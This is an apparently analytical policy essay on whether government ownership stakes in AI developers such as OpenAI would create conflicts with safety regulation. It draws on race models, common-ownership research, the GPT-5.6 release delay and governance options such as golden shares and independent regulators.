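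These findings apply only loosely to AI. A developer that was 5 percent publicly owned would still have private managers who worried about fines, lawsuits and competitors, so it would have little reason to comply less. The evidence on penalties is more relevant, because it suggests that regulators go easier on publicly owned facilities. With AI, this leniency would be a bigger concern in decisions about blocking products than in decisions about fines. If a regulator blocked an OpenAI product, a public fund with a 5 percent stake would lose money and the Treasury would collect nothing. If the regulator instead fined OpenAI $1 billion, the fund would lose about $50 million, but the Treasury would collect the full $1 billion.

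### What a delay would cost the public

Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $850 billion. If officials delayed a release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the government's stake would lose about $4 billion. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned against any arrangement that makes the government less willing to regulate for fear of reducing the value of its holdings, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*.

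One reply is that the government already has such an interest through taxes. This is right in purely financial terms. If OpenAI's value falls by $85 billion because investors expect lower profits after a 21 percent tax, they must expect about $108 billion less in profits before tax. The Treasury would lose about $23 billion of that, over five times the fund's loss. Losses and foreign profits would reduce the figure in practice, but a 5 percent stake would still add only modestly to the government's existing interest. A 50 percent stake would add $42.5 billion, nearly tripling it.

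The political effect could be larger than the financial one. Few people notice when the Treasury's expected revenue for the 2030s goes down, but a fall in a share price is on the news the same day. Dividends could also make voters care, if they were big enough. A 10 percent cut would take only about 60 cents from the $6 or so a year that each American might get from a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. It would cost a family of four about $400 a year if each person received roughly $1,000, which is Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate for a half stake in the industry. Payments of that size do influence elections. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship of Alaska in 2018 after promising much larger dividends.

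If a government could measure the danger accurately, $4 billion would rarely change its decision, because a 10 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion. But regulators usually have to act before anyone knows the odds. When the AEC's commissioners approved a reactor in 1956, they assumed that later tests would answer the safety questions, because they wanted the programme to go ahead. A financial stake would probably make AI regulators more optimistic in the same way when the evidence is unclear.

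### The GPT-5.6 delay

In June 2026 the Trump administration delayed an OpenAI release without owning any of the company. Sam Altman discussed the new model, GPT-5.6, with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* noted that Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without prior approval. On June 26 OpenAI postponed the full launch at the government's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

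Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed the government's clearance to use the model. About 20 organisations received access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first such controls on an AI model, and Anthropic had disabled both for most of June. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's 5 percent offer six days after the GPT-5.6 delay. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House then cleared GPT-5.6 after technical testing. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

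There is little evidence that OpenAI traded shares for approval, though these events could look that way. Altman had first suggested a public stake in early 2025, officials tested the model before they cleared it, and OpenAI gave the government no shares. The bigger problem is that the same people handled both subjects. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman is understood to have raised the idea of a stake with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Fortune (2026) reported that he also discussed the release with them. Officials in that position can't easily prove that one discussion did not affect the other.

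Axios observed that if the government took a stake in OpenAI, it would have a "vested interest" in deciding whether to limit one of the company's models. Approving a model might look like a favour to a company the government partly owned, and delaying a competitor's model might look like protecting the government's investment. Equal stakes in all the developers would reduce the worry about delays but not the worry about approvals.

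### Could a common owner slow the race?

Another argument for public ownership is that it would make AI safer. An owner of one developer gains when that company beats its rivals, and may accept some danger to win. An owner with equal shares in every developer doesn't care which one wins and would lose money from a disaster at any of them, so they should prefer a slower, safer race.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such races in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. *Enmity*, written *e*, is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values a rival's safe victory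 at 1 − *e*, so at an enmity of 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which makes winning worth just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower has no reason to cut corners. If the leader instead chose 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.6. That would be better for it than letting the leader win, which would be worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The leader therefore stops at 0.5. In general, with two teams, the winner's safety is the size of the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

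| Enmity | Winner's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | None |

A company that cares only about its own profit has an enmity of 1, since it earns nothing if a rival wins. A common owner could lower that number, but how much depends heavily on the size of its stake. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a formula for how much weight managers would give to a rival's profits if they served each shareholder in proportion to its holding. Suppose a public fund owns 5 percent of each of two companies, and a separate private owner holds the rest of each. The managers would value a dollar of the rival's profit at about 0.3 cents, and enmity would barely fall below 1. If the fund owned half of each company, they would value it at 50 cents. Enmity would fall to 0.5, and the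 winner's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

The formula gives a small fund much more influence if the other shareholders are tiny and scattered, which is not the case at OpenAI or SpaceX. A stake of the size OpenAI discussed would therefore do almost nothing to slow a race. Even a large stake would not cover Chinese developers or change the minds of founders who want to win for reasons other than money. Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic, and the two still compete hard.

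In the model, teams can also become more reckless when they know how close their rivals are, and a public fund with directors on every board could easily spread that knowledge.

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. Large investment firms own shares in several competing American airlines, and *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, compared ticket prices on the same routes as the overlap between the airlines' owners changed. One change came in 2009, when BlackRock bought a rival investment firm for reasons unrelated to air fares. The paper estimated that common ownership had made tickets 3 to 7 percent more expensive.

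Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in a 2022 reply. The original study's measure combined airline ownership with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the result came from the passenger shares, which can move with fares for many other reasons, and not from ownership. Researchers also disagree about how investors with small stakes would get airlines to compete less. The original study is therefore weak support for the idea that a public fund could calm an AI race. If the study is right, the same influence would also make AI more expensive, and companies could keep the extra profit without spending any of it on safety.

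The Sanders bill's ban on coordinating competitors would mostly prevent its commission from coordinating a pause across companies, since the U.S. Senate text makes no exception for safety. If the commission voted for the same six-month pause at OpenAI and Anthropic, it would probably break the ban, because the timing of new models is central to how the two compete. It could still favour caution at each company separately, but each would have to worry that the other would not wait.

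Companies that try to slow down together face a similar problem. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Speeches in favour of the same policy are poor evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to oppose a joint pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A federal law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because complying with it would not be an illegal agreement.

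### Votes, vetoes and rules

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous release could use its votes as a shareholder, a golden share or ordinary regulation. They differ in how quickly they work, what officials would know and who could hold those officials responsible:

| Method | Speed | Information | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote | Usually weeks | Mostly what other shareholders know | Good if the fund must publish its votes |
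| Directors on the board | Hours or days, if they have a majority | The company's own records | Weak, since boards meet in private |
| Golden share | Days, if it covers releases | Whatever its terms require | Depends on who holds it |
| Safety regulation | Years to set up, then days or weeks | Test results and direct access to the model | Published rules and appeals to a court |

Shareholder votes are badly suited to controlling the release of a model, because a company could release it before the vote. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a meeting, and a large listed company normally needs several weeks.

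A golden share would be much faster. Its terms could require the company to notify the government of each new model and let it veto the release, much as the US Steel share covers plant closures. But the government would need experts to judge the model, and if the veto belonged to the president personally, as at US Steel, the president might use it without publishing reasons. The veto would also apply only to companies that had issued such a share, so it would not stop a new developer from releasing an equally dangerous model.

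Regulation can cover every developer, and it can start earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a system for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs, and might later need its approval to start one. Before a release, a regulator could order more tests or stronger safeguards. Starting early matters because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could misuse it, before anyone decides to sell it.

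Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however, and the rules would need regular updates as training became more efficient. Belfield also proposed an international agency that would promote AI research and monitor safety. The AEC's record is a good reason to give those jobs to separate bodies.

The GPT-5.6 delay came close to this kind of regulation, but it lacked a clear legal procedure. The Next Web reported that in June Trump had signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Officials acted within days and finished within about two weeks, so the government did not need shares to move quickly. The process needed a published standard for approval and a way to appeal, both of which Congress could supply without buying any part of OpenAI.

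### What a government might demand as an owner

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can be less cautious than an AI company, though those who want public control of AI usually imagine a more cautious owner. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

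In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

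Anthropic could fight the government in court because it was a separate company with its own policies. If a public fund controlled the board, the company's directors could drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. No court would then hear a claim of retaliation, because the company would have changed its own policy. The Sanders bill's independent commission would make this harder, but only until a president replaced enough of its members.

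A government could also demand changes to a model's answers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. That order covered the government's own purchases, but as a controlling owner, the government could seek the same changes in the version everyone uses and present them as a business decision.

It is reasonable to argue that elected officials, rather than a company's executives, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress can do this by passing a law, which people can read, debate and challenge in court, whereas a government with a controlling stake in the company could decide in a private board meeting.

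### Possible safeguards

Non-voting shares would stop the government from making these demands as an owner. But they would not remove the financial conflict, because a non-voting share loses as much value as an ordinary one when a regulator blocks a product. The government could also still pressure the company through contracts, export controls and approvals.

Congress could reduce the financial conflict by placing the shares in a fund that regulators do not control. It could require the fund's managers to invest for the public's benefit and bar them from contact with the officials who review models. It could also bar those officials from talks about shares. That rule would have kept Lutnick and Bessent from discussing both shares and model reviews with Altman.

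The fund could also sell most of its AI shares over time and buy a broad range of investments, like those Norway's fund holds. If OpenAI made up only 2 percent of a $42.5 billion fund, a fall of a tenth in the company's value would cost the public $85 million instead of about $4 billion. But the public would lose whatever small influence it had over the race between AI developers.

A separate safety regulator is the most useful protection, because it would help even if the government owned nothing. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that a regulator needs its own researchers and a budget that does not depend on the industry's growth. The regulator should not receive any of the fund's income, because its staff would then have the same reason as shareholders to want a high share price.

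Legal independence may not protect a regulator from a president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said the president had given no cause. If a president could dismiss an AI regulator's members in the same way, the regulator would find it hard to block a release that the White House wanted, particularly if millions of voters were expecting a dividend from the company.
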